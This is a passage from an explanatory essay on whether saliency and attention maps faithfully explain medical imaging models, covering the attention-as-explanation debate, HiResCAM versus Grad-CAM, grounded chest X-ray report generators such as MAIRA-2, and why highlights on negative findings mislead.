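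For the second, they held the rest of the network fixed and searched for weights $\tilde\alpha$ as different as possible from the original weights $\hat\alpha$. In its simplest form, the search is

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\hat\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha),\hat y(\hat\alpha)\big)\le\varepsilon .$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of weights are, from 0 to about 0.69. Total variation distance (TVD) measures the change in the output probabilities, which the search limited to $\varepsilon = 0.01$ for classification. For many texts, the search found weights that differed from the original ones by close to the maximum. One film review had a score of 0.01, meaning clearly negative, with heavy attention on the word "waste". Weights that favoured "was" also gave 0.01. Anyone who saw only the second map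 would think that "was" had made the review negative.

The four-region X-ray from earlier helps explain when this can happen. With the attention weights for "effusion", the blended vector scores about 3.1. Swapping the weights of the right lower and left upper regions, 0.79 and 0.04, lowers the score to about −0.3, because only the right lower region shows dense fluid. Now suppose earlier layers had copied information about the fluid into all four vectors, so that each would score between 3.0 and 3.2 by itself. Because a weighted average can't fall outside the range of the numbers it averages, every possible attention map would then give a score between 3.0 and 3.2, including one that highlighted the healthy lung.

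Jain and Wallace found an exception that resembles the first case. In hospital discharge notes for patients with diabetes, a word such as "diabetic" is enough to establish the diagnosis, and moving attention away from it changed the output a lot. Moving attention usually made little difference in notes for patients without diabetes.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but objected to how Jain and Wallace obtained the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had disconnected the weights from the part of the network that computes them and run a separate search for every text, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also say that people offer attention as *an* explanation, and that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

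Their experiments partly support this reply. They first trained models that gave every word equal weight. On one set of news articles, this barely lowered the F1 score, from 0.964 to 0.960, so there was little for attention to explain. As they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes notes, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706. Next they trained complete models to reproduce the original outputs with different attention weights. One such model for film reviews kept an F1 of 0.906 while its weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.405 on the scale that ends at 0.69. Models can therefore produce similar outputs with different attention, but Jain and Wallace's method had exaggerated how freely the weights can vary.

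Finally, they gave the weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the weights of a model trained to attend elsewhere. The original weights evidently contain some information about which words matter. (On notes about anaemia the alternative weights did just as well as the originals.)

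Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply defends attention less fully than its title suggests. They accept that alternative weights should concern anyone who wants a single faithful explanation, and they consider it still largely unanswered whether high attention on an input leads the model to its output. In a separate experiment, Serrano and Smith removed words in order of importance and measured how soon the model's decision changed. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that multiplying attention by its gradient gave a better order in this test than attention alone. That is a good reason to use hybrid maps, as Wollek and colleagues do on chest X-rays.

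The same arithmetic applies to images, because soft attention over regions also uses a weighted average. A developer can also repeat the equal-weights check by retraining a report generator with equal weights on all regions. If its reports are just as good, there is little for the attention map to explain. Jain and Wallace's numbers don't carry over, because they tested classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another, and left out models that generate text. The problem may be worse for images in one respect, since a patch of lung usually has neighbours that look much like it, while the word "diabetic" may have no substitute in a note.

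### Bright patches with little in them

Something like the second version of the four-region example is normal in a transformer, because information mixes between layers, as Abnar and Zuidema described. The last layer's weights may accurately show what that layer combined, but they don't reliably show which part of the film the information came from.

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found that attention maps from most modern vision transformers had isolated bright spots in the background of photographs. In one large model, DINOv2, about 2% of the patches had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These patches looked almost the same as their neighbours, so they added little information.

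Darcet and colleagues tested what the long vectors contained by training simple linear models on them. These models identified a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary vector and 22.8% of the time from a long one. The long vectors were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels. But the linear models classified photographs of aircraft with 79.1% accuracy from one randomly chosen long vector, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues infer that the image model finds patches with little in them and reuses their vectors to store information about the whole image.

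Some image models store a summary of a whole everyday photograph in one of its featureless patches. X-rays have featureless patches too, such as the black background beside the neck. If a radiology model does the same thing, a bright corner on its attention map may be an empty patch where the model stores a summary of the whole film, which may be harmless. But the model may instead be relying on a hospital's marker in that corner, a shortcut that would be a serious fault.

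*See What You Are Told* (2025) describes a similar problem in vision-language models, where some image patches receive high attention although they are unrelated to the word in question. The vectors of these patches have extreme values in the same few positions as the vector of the start-of-text marker, which is known to attract attention in language models. Researchers call such places attention sinks. Because the high attention comes from the patch's own vector rather than the word, the maps for "effusion" and "the" could have the same brightest spot.

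Darcet and colleagues' remedy is to add a few blank vectors, called registers, that belong to no part of the image. Retraining with registers removed the long vectors and made the attention maps smooth, while accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids the retraining by editing the few neurons that create the long vectors. The maps look much better with either method, but a register has no place on the film, so an overlay can't show the attention that goes to it. If the model now keeps its summary of the film in the registers, the smooth map omits an important part of what the model uses.

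This pattern doesn't hold in every model. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, confirmed most of the findings for the largest DINOv2 model, including that registers clean up its maps. But in a smaller DINOv2 model, bright spots in the attention map appeared at patches with vectors of normal length. They also found long vectors in some small models, so size alone doesn't explain them. In transformers that process the image at several scales, the long vectors held different kinds of information. The cause is still unknown, so a developer has to examine each model separately, preferably by hiding regions and checking whether the answer changes. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, report that attention in several medical models didn't track the regions that changed the answer when hidden.

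### Where the model looked, but not what it found there

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that even a perfectly faithful map would show only where the useful information was. A bright patch on a map for pneumonia might cover some white shadow, a stretch of the heart border, several blood vessels and a faint texture in the pixels. The model may have used the shadow, as a radiologist would, or the texture, which may mean nothing clinically. The map does not show which, so readers have to decide for themselves, and they will tend to assume that the model used whatever they find important.

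Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor about a decision for an individual patient. They want developers to validate models thoroughly instead, using data from the original hospital and elsewhere, and warn against making explanations a condition for clinical use. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown they work. The hip-fracture audit supports this view, since no single map could have revealed the changed balance of errors at Stanford.

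Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, asked 336 students to learn to tell similar bird species apart. After each guess, some students saw the correct species with labelled arrows pointing to its distinguishing features, some saw a coloured map of the same features, and some saw only the right answer. Students who saw the arrows learned faster. The maps gave no significant advantage over having no explanation, even though Pazzani and colleagues had drawn them by hand in exactly the right places. The students who saw the maps had the correct locations but evidently needed the labels as well, though learning to identify birds isn't the same as checking a diagnosis.

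Pazzani and colleagues also trained two networks on the same data, differing only in their random starting weights. On the same photograph, Grad-CAM highlighted one field mark for the first network and a different one for the second, though birdwatchers use both. Each map may have been accurate about its own network, which had learned one sufficient way to tell the species apart. A doctor who reads such a map as a summary of the evidence on the film would miss the signs that the network didn't use.

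Radiologists give each other much more than a location when they explain an image. Kaufman and Kirsh (2023), in *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning*, observed seven radiologists and six trainees explaining 12 chest X-rays to other practitioners. The speaker typically started by pointing to a region, then described the finding in radiological terms, such as an opacity with a hazy edge, gave a likely diagnosis, and sometimes suggested a next step such as a CT scan. Speakers also said how sure they were and mentioned alternatives. A map with "pulmonary edema, p = 0.824" beside it gives the region, the diagnosis and a number for certainty, but not the features that connect the region to the diagnosis.

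Kaufman and Kirsh propose that AI explanations should follow the same steps. This would give clinicians more to check and answer the complaint about where and what, but it wouldn't answer the critics' first argument. Adding "hazy opacity, probably infection" next to a highlighted region makes the explanation more plausible than a map alone, but the words may have as little to do with the model's computation as the colours do. Kaufman and Kirsh studied how people explain, and didn't test whether software that imitated them would lead to better decisions.

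### What a partial check is worth

Defenders of maps can accept much of this and still want them. Wiegreffe and Pinter call attention a vehicle of partial transparency because it shows one real step of the computation, even if other steps matter too. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still uses this defence for a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case, and supports it by removing the sentences with the most attention and checking whether the predictions change. This test is a better defence than the map's appearance, and a developer could run it on regions of an X-ray.

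Even critics see some value in maps. Pazzani and colleagues say that maps unquestionably help developers, especially to find classifiers that focus on irrelevant parts of the image. Cinà and colleagues argue that clinicians may also catch problems with maps that validation missed. For example, a highlighted chest tube is worth investigating even if the map is only roughly faithful.

The value of checking the map depends on how much more often maps look wrong when the output is wrong. Suppose a model writes 100 reports, 10 of which are wrong, and the map looks wrong for 30% of the wrong reports and 10% of the right ones. Then 12 reports have maps that look wrong, and 3 of those reports are wrong. A map that looks wrong therefore raises the chance of an error from 10% to 25%, which is well worth a second look. The other 88 reports have convincing maps, and 7 of them are wrong, so a convincing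 map lowers the chance of an error only from 10% to 8%.

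## The case for building localisation into the model

A convincing map would be more useful if its developer could guarantee that it showed how the model calculated its score. Some researchers therefore want to take the map directly from the sum that produces the score, so that it shows something about how the model reached its answer. Others want to train the model to output a box with each finding, as a radiologist might draw one. People easily confuse these proposals because both mark the image, but the box may only be another part of the answer rather than evidence of how the model reached it.

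### Keeping each gradient in its place

Because Grad-CAM averages gradients over the grid, it can highlight a region that counted against the finding, as Draelos and Carin (2020) show in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Take a single feature map on a 2 by 2 grid, and the gradient of the score at each position:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&3\\3&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

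Suppose the feature responds to dense white shadow. More shadow raises the score in three of the regions but lowers it in the top left. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to (−1 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2 and multiplies the whole feature map by 2. HiResCAM, the replacement that Draelos and Carin propose, multiplies each value by its own gradient:

$$\text{Grad-CAM: }\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{HiResCAM: }\begin{pmatrix}-2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

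Grad-CAM makes the top left the brightest region, although the shadow there lowered the score by 2. The bottom right, which raised the score by 3, appears half as bright. HiResCAM highlights only the bottom right once the software sets negative values to zero.

With several feature maps $A^k$, HiResCAM adds up the products:

$$H^c=\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying matching positions. The proof that this map is faithful is short. If the network ends in one fully connected layer, its score is a weighted sum of every value in the last grid plus a constant,

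$$y^c=\sum_k\sum_{i,j} w^{c,k}_{ij}A^k_{ij}+b^c .$$

The gradient for each value is its weight, so HiResCAM's cells are the terms of the sum, grouped by position, and they add up to the score minus the constant. In the example, HiResCAM's cells add up to 1, which is what this feature contributed, while Grad-CAM's cells add up to 6.

HiResCAM's guarantee holds only for maps taken at the last convolutional layer of a convolutional network, and only if a single fully connected layer follows it. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map for networks that average each feature over the grid before the final layer, such as ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, so choosing between them makes no practical difference there. Neither method has a guarantee for networks that end in several fully connected layers. The proof also doesn't cover transformers, which most current report-writing models use.

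Draelos and Carin say HiResCAM shows the locations the model used. This slightly overstates what they prove, because HiResCAM, like the class activation map, describes only the last step of the computation. A bright cell over the lung can still contain information from just outside it.

Draelos and Carin also asked crowd workers to compare the two kinds of map on 250 randomly chosen pairs of a photograph and an object in it. For most kinds of object, the workers judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's highlights also overlapped slightly better with outlines of the objects. Grad-CAM therefore looked better for these networks, even though it lacks the guarantee. Draelos and Carin conclude that only a proof can establish that a method is faithful, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg would also accept tests that erase parts of the input.

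### Penalising evidence from the wrong organ

A faithful map may show that the model is using the wrong part of the scan. In *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes*, Draelos and Carin (2021) tried to correct this during training. They used 36,316 chest CT scans, each a stack of cross-sectional slices, and built AxialNet, a network that scores every slice for 80 abnormalities and averages the slice scores. An average is also a weighted sum, so the HiResCAM guarantee still applies.

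When AxialNet was trained only on which abnormalities each scan contained, its maps sometimes highlighted unexpected places. For one overweight patient, the score for atherosclerosis (hardened, narrowed arteries) in the great vessels was 170% above average, but the map highlighted fat in the body wall. Obesity is a risk factor for atherosclerosis, so a model can use body fat as a shortcut for predicting it. A thinner patient with obvious calcium deposits in the vessel scored only 108% above average.

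To discourage such shortcuts, Draelos and Carin added a penalty, the mask loss, for evidence outside the organ where the abnormality is found:

$$L_{\text{mask}}=-\sum_{i\ \text{outside the organ}}\log(1-a_i).$$

Here $a_i$ is the value of the HiResCAM map at position $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1. A value of 0.1 outside the organ adds about 0.11 to the penalty, and a value of 0.9 adds 2.30. Positions inside the organ add nothing, so the model can use a small part of the lung for a small nodule. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus one third of this penalty.

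The penalty requires an allowed region for every abnormality in every scan. Draelos and Carin estimate that marking these regions by hand would take 30 years of work at one second per mark. Their software instead extracts each abnormality's location from the radiologist's report and outlines the two lungs and the mediastinum (the space between the lungs that holds the heart and great vessels).

With the mask loss, the average share of the highlighted area that fell in the right organ rose from 20.7% to 27.6%, a relative gain of 33%, but nearly three-quarters of the area was still outside it. In Grad-CAM maps of the same two models, the shares were 20.1% and 21.4%, so a developer who relied on Grad-CAM would have thought that the mask loss had barely worked. In the thinner patient, the new model's map was more concentrated on the vessel, and the atherosclerosis score rose to 157% above average.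 This would be expected if the model had stopped relying on fat, but it comes from a single case study.

Designing a network so that its maps are faithful doesn't necessarily make it less accurate. In a comparison on a smaller set of scans, AxialNet had a median AUC of 0.675, against 0.663 for an earlier network whose structure doesn't allow such maps. Both figures are low, and Draelos and Carin say AxialNet isn't accurate enough for clinical use.

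They also warn that a model can look at "the right region for the wrong reasons". For example, it might detect pneumonia from image-compression artefacts within the lungs, and nobody looking at the map could tell. The mask loss wouldn't help, because the artefacts are inside the allowed region. It may make the remaining shortcuts harder to notice, since it removes the odd highlights that would lead someone to investigate. AxialNet's maps also sometimes highlight only one nodule out of many.

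### Writing each sentence from one region

A report generator can make the region part of the computation by restricting the image information its language model receives. *Interactive and Explainable Region-guided Radiology Report Generation* (Tanida, Müller and colleagues, 2023) starts with a detector that draws boxes around 29 parts of the chest and summarises the image features inside each box as 1,024 numbers. A classifier then selects the parts to mention, and a language model writes a sentence or two about each from its 1,024 numbers and the words written so far. The report consists of these sentences, with near-duplicates removed.

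Each sentence therefore depends on its box by design. A radiologist can test this by drawing a new box and having the model describe that area. If the sentence stays the same wherever the box goes, the model is repeating stock phrases rather than describing the area. This is a serious risk because most reports describe mostly normal anatomy, and a language model can learn to write "the lungs are clear" while making little use of the image.

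The boxes outline anatomy, so a box around the right lung doesn't show where in the lung the nodule is. The features inside a box also carry some information from its surroundings, as the cells in a HiResCAM map do. When the detector misses a part of the chest, the model generates no text about it, so a reader can't tell a missed region from one that the classifier labelled unremarkable.

This design also needs a great deal of labelled data. Tanida and colleagues trained their model on 166,512 chest X-rays from a public dataset in which software had already drawn the anatomical boxes and matched report sentences to them.

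### Grounded reports

Clinicians checking a report would rather have a box around the finding than an attention map. In *MAIRA-2*, Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) define a grounded report as a list of sentences that each describe at most one finding, with one or more boxes if the finding has a specific location. Normal anatomy and negative findings get no box. The researchers expect boxes to help most with findings that are hard to locate from words alone, such as a small pneumothorax or a mass behind the heart.

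MAIRA-2 is a vision-language model that writes such reports for chest X-rays. It divides each film into 1,369 patches and passes their features to a language model with 7 billion parameters. Bannur and colleagues added 200 special words to the language model's vocabulary to represent 100 horizontal and 100 vertical positions. To draw a box, the model writes the coordinates of its top-left and bottom-right corners as four of these words, such as those for 12, 34, 56 and 78. The model learns to write these words the same way it learns to write "effusion". About 72,000 of its 511,000 training examples were grounded reports.

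Some of the data came from PadChest-GR, a dataset based on chest X-rays with Spanish reports. Bannur and colleagues say that GPT-4 split the reports into sentences about single findings and translated them into English, and that radiologists then drew boxes for every positive finding. Bannur's team used 3,183 of these films for training and 915 for testing, and also tested on GR-Bench, a private set from US hospitals.

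RadFact is a set of measures for scoring grounded reports. A language model checks whether the radiologist's report supports each generated sentence. If it does, the software compares the boxes, and the generated box passes if at least half its area lies inside the radiologist's boxes for the same finding. Among supported sentences with boxes, grounding precision is the share whose boxes pass. Spatial precision is stricter because it counts unsupported sentences with boxes as failures. Suppose a model writes ten sentences with boxes, the radiologist's report supports five of them, and four of those five have boxes that pass. Its grounding precision is 80% and its spatial precision is 40%.

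MAIRA-2's results were close to that example:

| | GR-Bench | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding precision | 68.8% | 80.2% |
| Spatial precision | 33.5% | 37.1% |

Dividing the second row by the first shows that the radiologist's report supported only about half of the sentences with boxes, 49% on GR-Bench and 46% on PadChest-GR. On GR-Bench, the report supported more than 70% of all generated sentences, so the sentences with boxes were less reliable than the rest, and a reader would be wrong to take a box as a sign of reliability. This difference is unsurprising, because the sentences without boxes include many easy statements about normal anatomy.

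RadFact is strict and may make MAIRA-2 look worse than it is. A sentence that correctly reports a pneumothorax but misses that it has improved counts as unsupported. A thoracic radiologist reviewed 20 of MAIRA-2's reports from GR-Bench and found 123 of the 135 sentences acceptable as written. Most of the errors were omissions.

The generated boxes seem to have been too large. On GR-Bench, they covered over 90% of the radiologists' boxes for correctly described findings, but nearly a third of the generated boxes failed the precision test. This may be because most of the grounded training examples came from a dataset whose annotators drew larger boxes.

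### A box can follow from the sentence alone

MAIRA-2 writes each sentence before drawing its box, so the box can't influence the sentence's wording. The model by Park and colleagues likewise answered first and then produced a map to support its answer. MAIRA-2's training also included some examples in which the prompt named a finding and the model had to draw a box around it. The finding was always present in those examples, so MAIRA-2 may well draw a sensible-looking box even when its own sentence describes a finding that isn't in the image, because that sentence plays the same role as the prompt.

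If the model wrote the box first, the box could influence the sentence but wouldn't have to. The language model would still receive all 1,369 patches and could take its evidence from any of them. Tanida and colleagues avoid most of this problem by giving the language model only the features from one box. But their boxes are limited to a fixed list of 29 anatomical regions, so they are less useful than the first model's boxes, though more closely linked to the sentences.

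MAIRA-2's boxes can still serve as justification. A box shows a definite location that a radiologist can mark as wrong, while a coloured patch on an attention map is often too vague to call wrong.

### Harrison.Rad 1.5 and maps read off afterwards

Not every developer has moved to built-in localisation. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language model from Harrison.ai that drafts reports for X-rays of most parts of the body and for mammograms. To provide evidence for an answer, software computes maps from the model's activations, gradients and attention weights, with no retraining. These include Grad-CAM for whole answers, gradient maps for single words, attention rollout and two other kinds of map. Mall and colleagues reason that agreement between methods is more trustworthy than any one map, but they call the work exploratory.

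Training on boxes is not the only way to reduce false findings. In a multi-reader study that Mall and colleagues cite, the model's predecessor, Harrison.Rad 1, had a hallucination rate of 5.7%, compared with 19.3% for MAIRA-2. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that boxes do harm.

Mall and colleagues tested the maps on two public datasets with marked regions, counting a hit when the highlighted region fell within the marked one:

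| Dataset | Correct answers | Map in the marked region |
|---|---|---|
| FracAtlas (fractures) | 90.2% | 78.7% |
| MS-CXR (chest X-rays) | 61.2% | 90.2% |

They note that the model "looks in the right place" on chest X-rays even when its answer is wrong, and take this as evidence of genuine visual grounding. But it also means that a clinician who trusted an answer because of its map would often be misled. Out of every 100 chest X-rays, about 39 answers were wrong and only about 10 maps missed, so at least 29 wrong answers came with a map in the right place. A clinician who examined the highlighted region themselves might still find what the model had missed. At least 11 in every 100 fracture films had a correct answer but a map that pointed elsewhere, and it's not possible to tell from the hit rate whether the model or the map was at fault.

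A test by Mall and colleagues illustrates the warning about right regions and wrong reasons. They gave the model a synthetic chest X-ray with an apple in the chest. It reported a left breast prosthesis and maintained this with high confidence when challenged. The map was concentrated on the apple, so it may have correctly shown where the evidence came from, even though the finding was wrong.

Mall and colleagues also looked for evidence of what the model recognises, which a map can't provide. For each of 17 chest findings, they identified a direction in the model's internal numbers that separates films with the finding from films without it. They then shifted the numbers forward or backward along that direction and measured how the model's score for the finding's name changed. For eight findings, including an enlarged heart and rib fractures, shifting forward raised the score and shifting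 backward lowered it, which is good evidence that the model uses those directions.

They classify the other nine as reliable for suppressing the finding, because pushing back lowered the score. But for eight of the nine, pushing forward also lowered it. The score for pleural effusion fell by 2.01 when they pushed back and by 3.20 when they pushed forward by the same amount. A fall in both directions may only mean that the push disrupted the model. A comparison with pushes in random directions would help settle this.

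### Training on where radiologists look

If a model can learn to output boxes, perhaps it can also learn to direct its attention as a radiologist does. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset large enough to try this. 501 radiologists and trainees from 71 countries explained chest X-rays aloud while using a cursor to trace the areas they were considering, producing 103,592 explanations and 6.6 million coordinates on 50,312 films. Cursor traces record where people chose to point, which isn't quite the same as where they looked, but pointing is arguably better suited to a model that has to justify its answers.

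Sharma and colleagues trained two versions of the same vision-language model, one on the explanations alone and the other on the explanations and coordinates. They then made Grad-CAM maps for both on 300 new films and correlated them with the radiologists' traces. Averaged over ten findings, the correlation was 0.083 for the version trained without coordinates and −0.004 for the version trained with them. Training with coordinates improved the correlation for consolidation and atelectasis but worsened it for five other findings, including pneumothorax and pneumonia. Both averages are close to zero, so the maps matched the traces poorly with or without coordinates.

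The coordinates did improve the model's output, even though its maps looked no more like a radiologist's attention. Across two outside datasets, accuracy rose from 52.3% to 62.7%. Radiologists also gave higher marks to the locations stated in the model's explanations, with the average rising from 4.00 to 4.33 out of 5 on one dataset and from 3.84 to 4.26 on the other.

One explanation is that the model learned to write better locations without changing which parts of the film it relied on. Another is that Grad-CAM gives a poor picture of this model, which HiResCAM's proof does not cover. Sharma and colleagues also ran an occlusion test, covering the region relevant to each finding with black pixels. The model still reported the finding in 4% of cases when trained with coordinates and 6% when trained without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The original model did so in 19.6%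 of cases, which suggests that the explanations accounted for most of the drop, though a black patch can itself disturb a model, as Wollek and colleagues warned. The coordinates also did not stop the model from inventing findings. When the researchers asked for an interpretation without supplying an X-ray, both versions described abnormalities every time.

Locations had a much clearer effect when Sharma and colleagues supplied them before the answer. Without training the original model further, they added a description of a radiologist's search path to its prompt. On films with disease where the model had found nothing correct, the best type of path recovered 70% of the missed findings, compared with 12% for random points. For MedGemma 1.5, Google's medical model, the same type of path recovered 76%, compared with 41% for random points, so part of the gain there came from adding any coordinates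 at all. But on normal films that the models had already read correctly, the search paths added 0.3 to 1.2 false findings per film.

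## What a highlight means when the finding is absent

Oakden-Rayner asks what to highlight on an X-ray that shows no fracture. This is hard to answer because saying a finding is absent is a claim about everything the reader searched. A highlight can support "fracture of the left femoral neck" because anyone can look there for the break. But "no fracture" depends on every bone on the film, and highlighting one healthy area doesn't show that the rest are intact.

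Much of an ordinary chest X-ray report consists of negative findings. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* that a system that marked every finding absent on every film would get 82.8% of the labels right on one public dataset and 91.1% on another. A display that makes sense only for positive findings therefore fails for a large share of what the software writes.

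*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) considers software that reads brain scans and answers "tumour" or "no tumour". Under its definition, a set of pixels explains an answer if it is as small as possible while meeting two conditions. Fixing those pixels at their present values must give the same answer in nearly all the images under consideration, whatever the other pixels are, and changing them, perhaps along with some others, must be able to give a different answer. The pixels of a tumour can meet these conditions for "tumour", but an explanation of "no tumour" has to include pixels from all the most likely sites, because fixing one healthy patch does not rule out a tumour elsewhere.

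When a disease is rare, a single arbitrary pixel could count as an explanation for its absence. Fewer than 1% of people develop a brain tumour in their lifetime, so almost every scan from a typical population gets the answer "no tumour", whatever that pixel's value. Chockler and Halpern avoid this absurd result by considering only scans of patients whose doctors suspected a tumour, and by requiring near certainty.

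They also explain why the usual software fails here. It ranks the pixels of an image by importance and builds an explanation from the highest-ranked ones, but when a tumour could be anywhere in the brain, every pixel matters equally to "no tumour". A map shows a ranking in colour, so software that has to draw one for a negative finding will still rank some pixels highest, and the reader will see a red patch beside the words "no tumour". That patch can arise in several ways, some of which have opposite meanings.

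### Attention that has to go somewhere

Softmax weights sum to one whether or not the image contains anything relevant. Suppose a report generator has written "no pleural" and is about to write "effusion", with weights of 0.24, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.26 on the four regions of the film. These weights are nearly equal, but software that stretches them so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1 will display 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, with one region in deep blue and another in full red. Dividing by the largest weight instead gives 0.92, 0.96, 0.96 and 1, which turns the whole film red.

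On the stretched scale, the region with a weight of 0.26 is exactly as red as the right lower region in the earlier example of a real effusion, where the weight was 0.79.

Liu and colleagues added a sentinel, an extra vector that belongs to no part of the image, so that their generator can put attention there instead of on an image region. This helps the model, but readers benefit only if the display includes the sentinel. If the sentinel takes 90% of the attention, the four regions share the remaining 10% as 0.024, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.026. Stretching these weights to run from 0 to 1 gives the same picture as before.

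### A red patch on a negative total

Maps that show contributions to a score have a different problem, which Draelos and Carin illustrate with two small HiResCAM maps. As usual, the software sets negative values to zero and divides the rest by the largest:

| Model's answer | Contributions | Total | Displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent, correctly | −3, 1, −4, 1 | −5 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Present, wrongly | 2, −1, 4, 2 | 7 | 0.5, 0, 1, 0.5 |

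Ignoring any constant in the score, the correct negative's total of −5 corresponds to a probability of 0.007, and the false alarm's total of 7 corresponds to a probability of 0.999. Yet the correct negative has two regions in full red, one more than the false alarm. Draelos and Carin warn readers not to assume that red means the model predicts the abnormality.

Small differences can decide whether the map shows any red. With contributions of −3, −1, −4 and −1, all four become zero and the map is blank. If one of the −1s were 0.01 instead, that region would be full red, although the total would still be about −8.

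In a correct negative, the red regions on a HiResCAM map are the parts of the scan that did most to raise the score, provided the network is one where HiResCAM's guarantee holds. These regions could be places that resemble the abnormality without being one, and a radiologist might well want a second look at them. However, when Draelos and Carin examined maps of CT scans with none of the labelled abnormalities, they saw little pattern. They say that a Grad-CAM map of a normal scan has no clear meaning, because its bright regions need not have raised the score.

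Some software discards the negative values even earlier. *Chester* (2019) describes a web-based chest X-ray tool that computes the gradient of a disease's score at each pixel and keeps only the positive values. Bright areas on its map show where making the X-ray slightly brighter would raise the score. On a healthy film, they mark where the model is sensitive to a change that hasn't happened. *Chester* also points out that the gradient can be high beside a nodule as well as on it, because the surroundings affect how much the nodule contributes to the score.

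### Everything except the suspicious part

So far the software has mapped the score for the disease. It can also map the score for the answer the model actually gave, which seems more sensible when that answer is "no". With a single score $S$, the two probabilities are

$$p(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-S}},\qquad p(\text{no})=1-p(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{S}}.$$

Replacing $S$ with $-S$ turns one formula into the other. The score for "no" is therefore the score for "yes" with its sign reversed, and so is every region's contribution. Here is a film with one suspicious region and three normal ones:

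| Region | Contribution to "yes" | Contribution to "no" | Displayed on the "no" map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Normal | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Normal | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Normal | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | −1 | 1 | |

The probability of "yes" is 0.27, so the model outputs "no". Its map highlights the three normal regions but not the suspicious one. This is complement highlighting, in which the map for a negative answer highlights everything except the region that would have supported a positive one.

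The map is faithful to the calculation, because the normal regions did raise the score for "no", but it is badly suited to checking the answer. A doctor who doubts a "no" wants to see the region with the strongest evidence for "yes", and the map does not highlight it.

Many classifiers compute separate scores for "yes" and "no" and pass both through a softmax, which gives

$$p(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_{\text{yes}}-S_{\text{no}})}}.$$

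Only the difference between the two scores affects the answer. If software mapped that difference, the map for "no" would again be the exact negative of the map for "yes", but software usually maps one raw score at a time. Suppose the four regions contribute 4, 1, 1 and 5 to "yes" and 1, 2, 2 and 7 to "no". The differences are 3, −1, −1 and −2, as in the table, and the probability is still 0.27. But the last region is the brightest on both maps, even though on balance it counted against the disease. Any amount a region adds equally to both scores appears on both maps but cancels out of the answer.

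Training partly limits this. With the usual two-class loss, each update changes a final-layer weight for "yes" and the matching weight for "no" by equal and opposite amounts. Their sum stays at its starting value, so if the starting weights were small, the raw maps will be nearly but not exactly complementary.

Liu and colleagues saw something similar in a model to which this algebra doesn't apply. When a disease was present, their generator's attention map for its name covered roughly the right place. When the name followed a word such as "no", the map tended to cover the rest of the image. They suggest the model may be checking the rest of the image for missed symptoms before reporting that the patient is free of disease.

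That seems an unlikely way to rule out an effusion. Fluid collects at the bottom of the chest, so the lower corners of the lungs are the place to search, and a complementary map leaves those corners dark. A simpler explanation is that "effusion" is easy to predict after "there is no pleural", so the model hardly needs the image at that word and its attention falls wherever it least disrupts the prediction. Liu and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two films and don't measure how common it is, so either explanation could be right. Hiding the bright regions and then the dark ones would be a way to test them.

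### When experts looked at the maps

In *Accelerating COVID-19 Differential Diagnosis with Explainable Ultrasound Image Analysis*, Born, Wiedemann and colleagues (2020) asked doctors about maps of healthy patients, which few researchers have done. They trained a network to sort lung ultrasound videos into COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia and healthy. Two experts then rated class activation maps for 50 correctly classified videos on a scale from −3 (only distracts) to 3 (very helpful for diagnosis). For maps from a network that hadn't trained on the video in question, the average ratings were 2.05 for pneumonia, 0 for healthy lungs and −0.25 for COVID-19.

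Attention maps should be more useful on healthy lung ultrasound videos than on many other normal scans, because a normal lung produces horizontal bright stripes called A-lines. The maps highlighted these stripes in about 60% of the normal recordings. A hip without a fracture has no equivalent sign, so if experts found the maps no help even on healthy lungs, they would probably find them even less useful on a normal hip X-ray.

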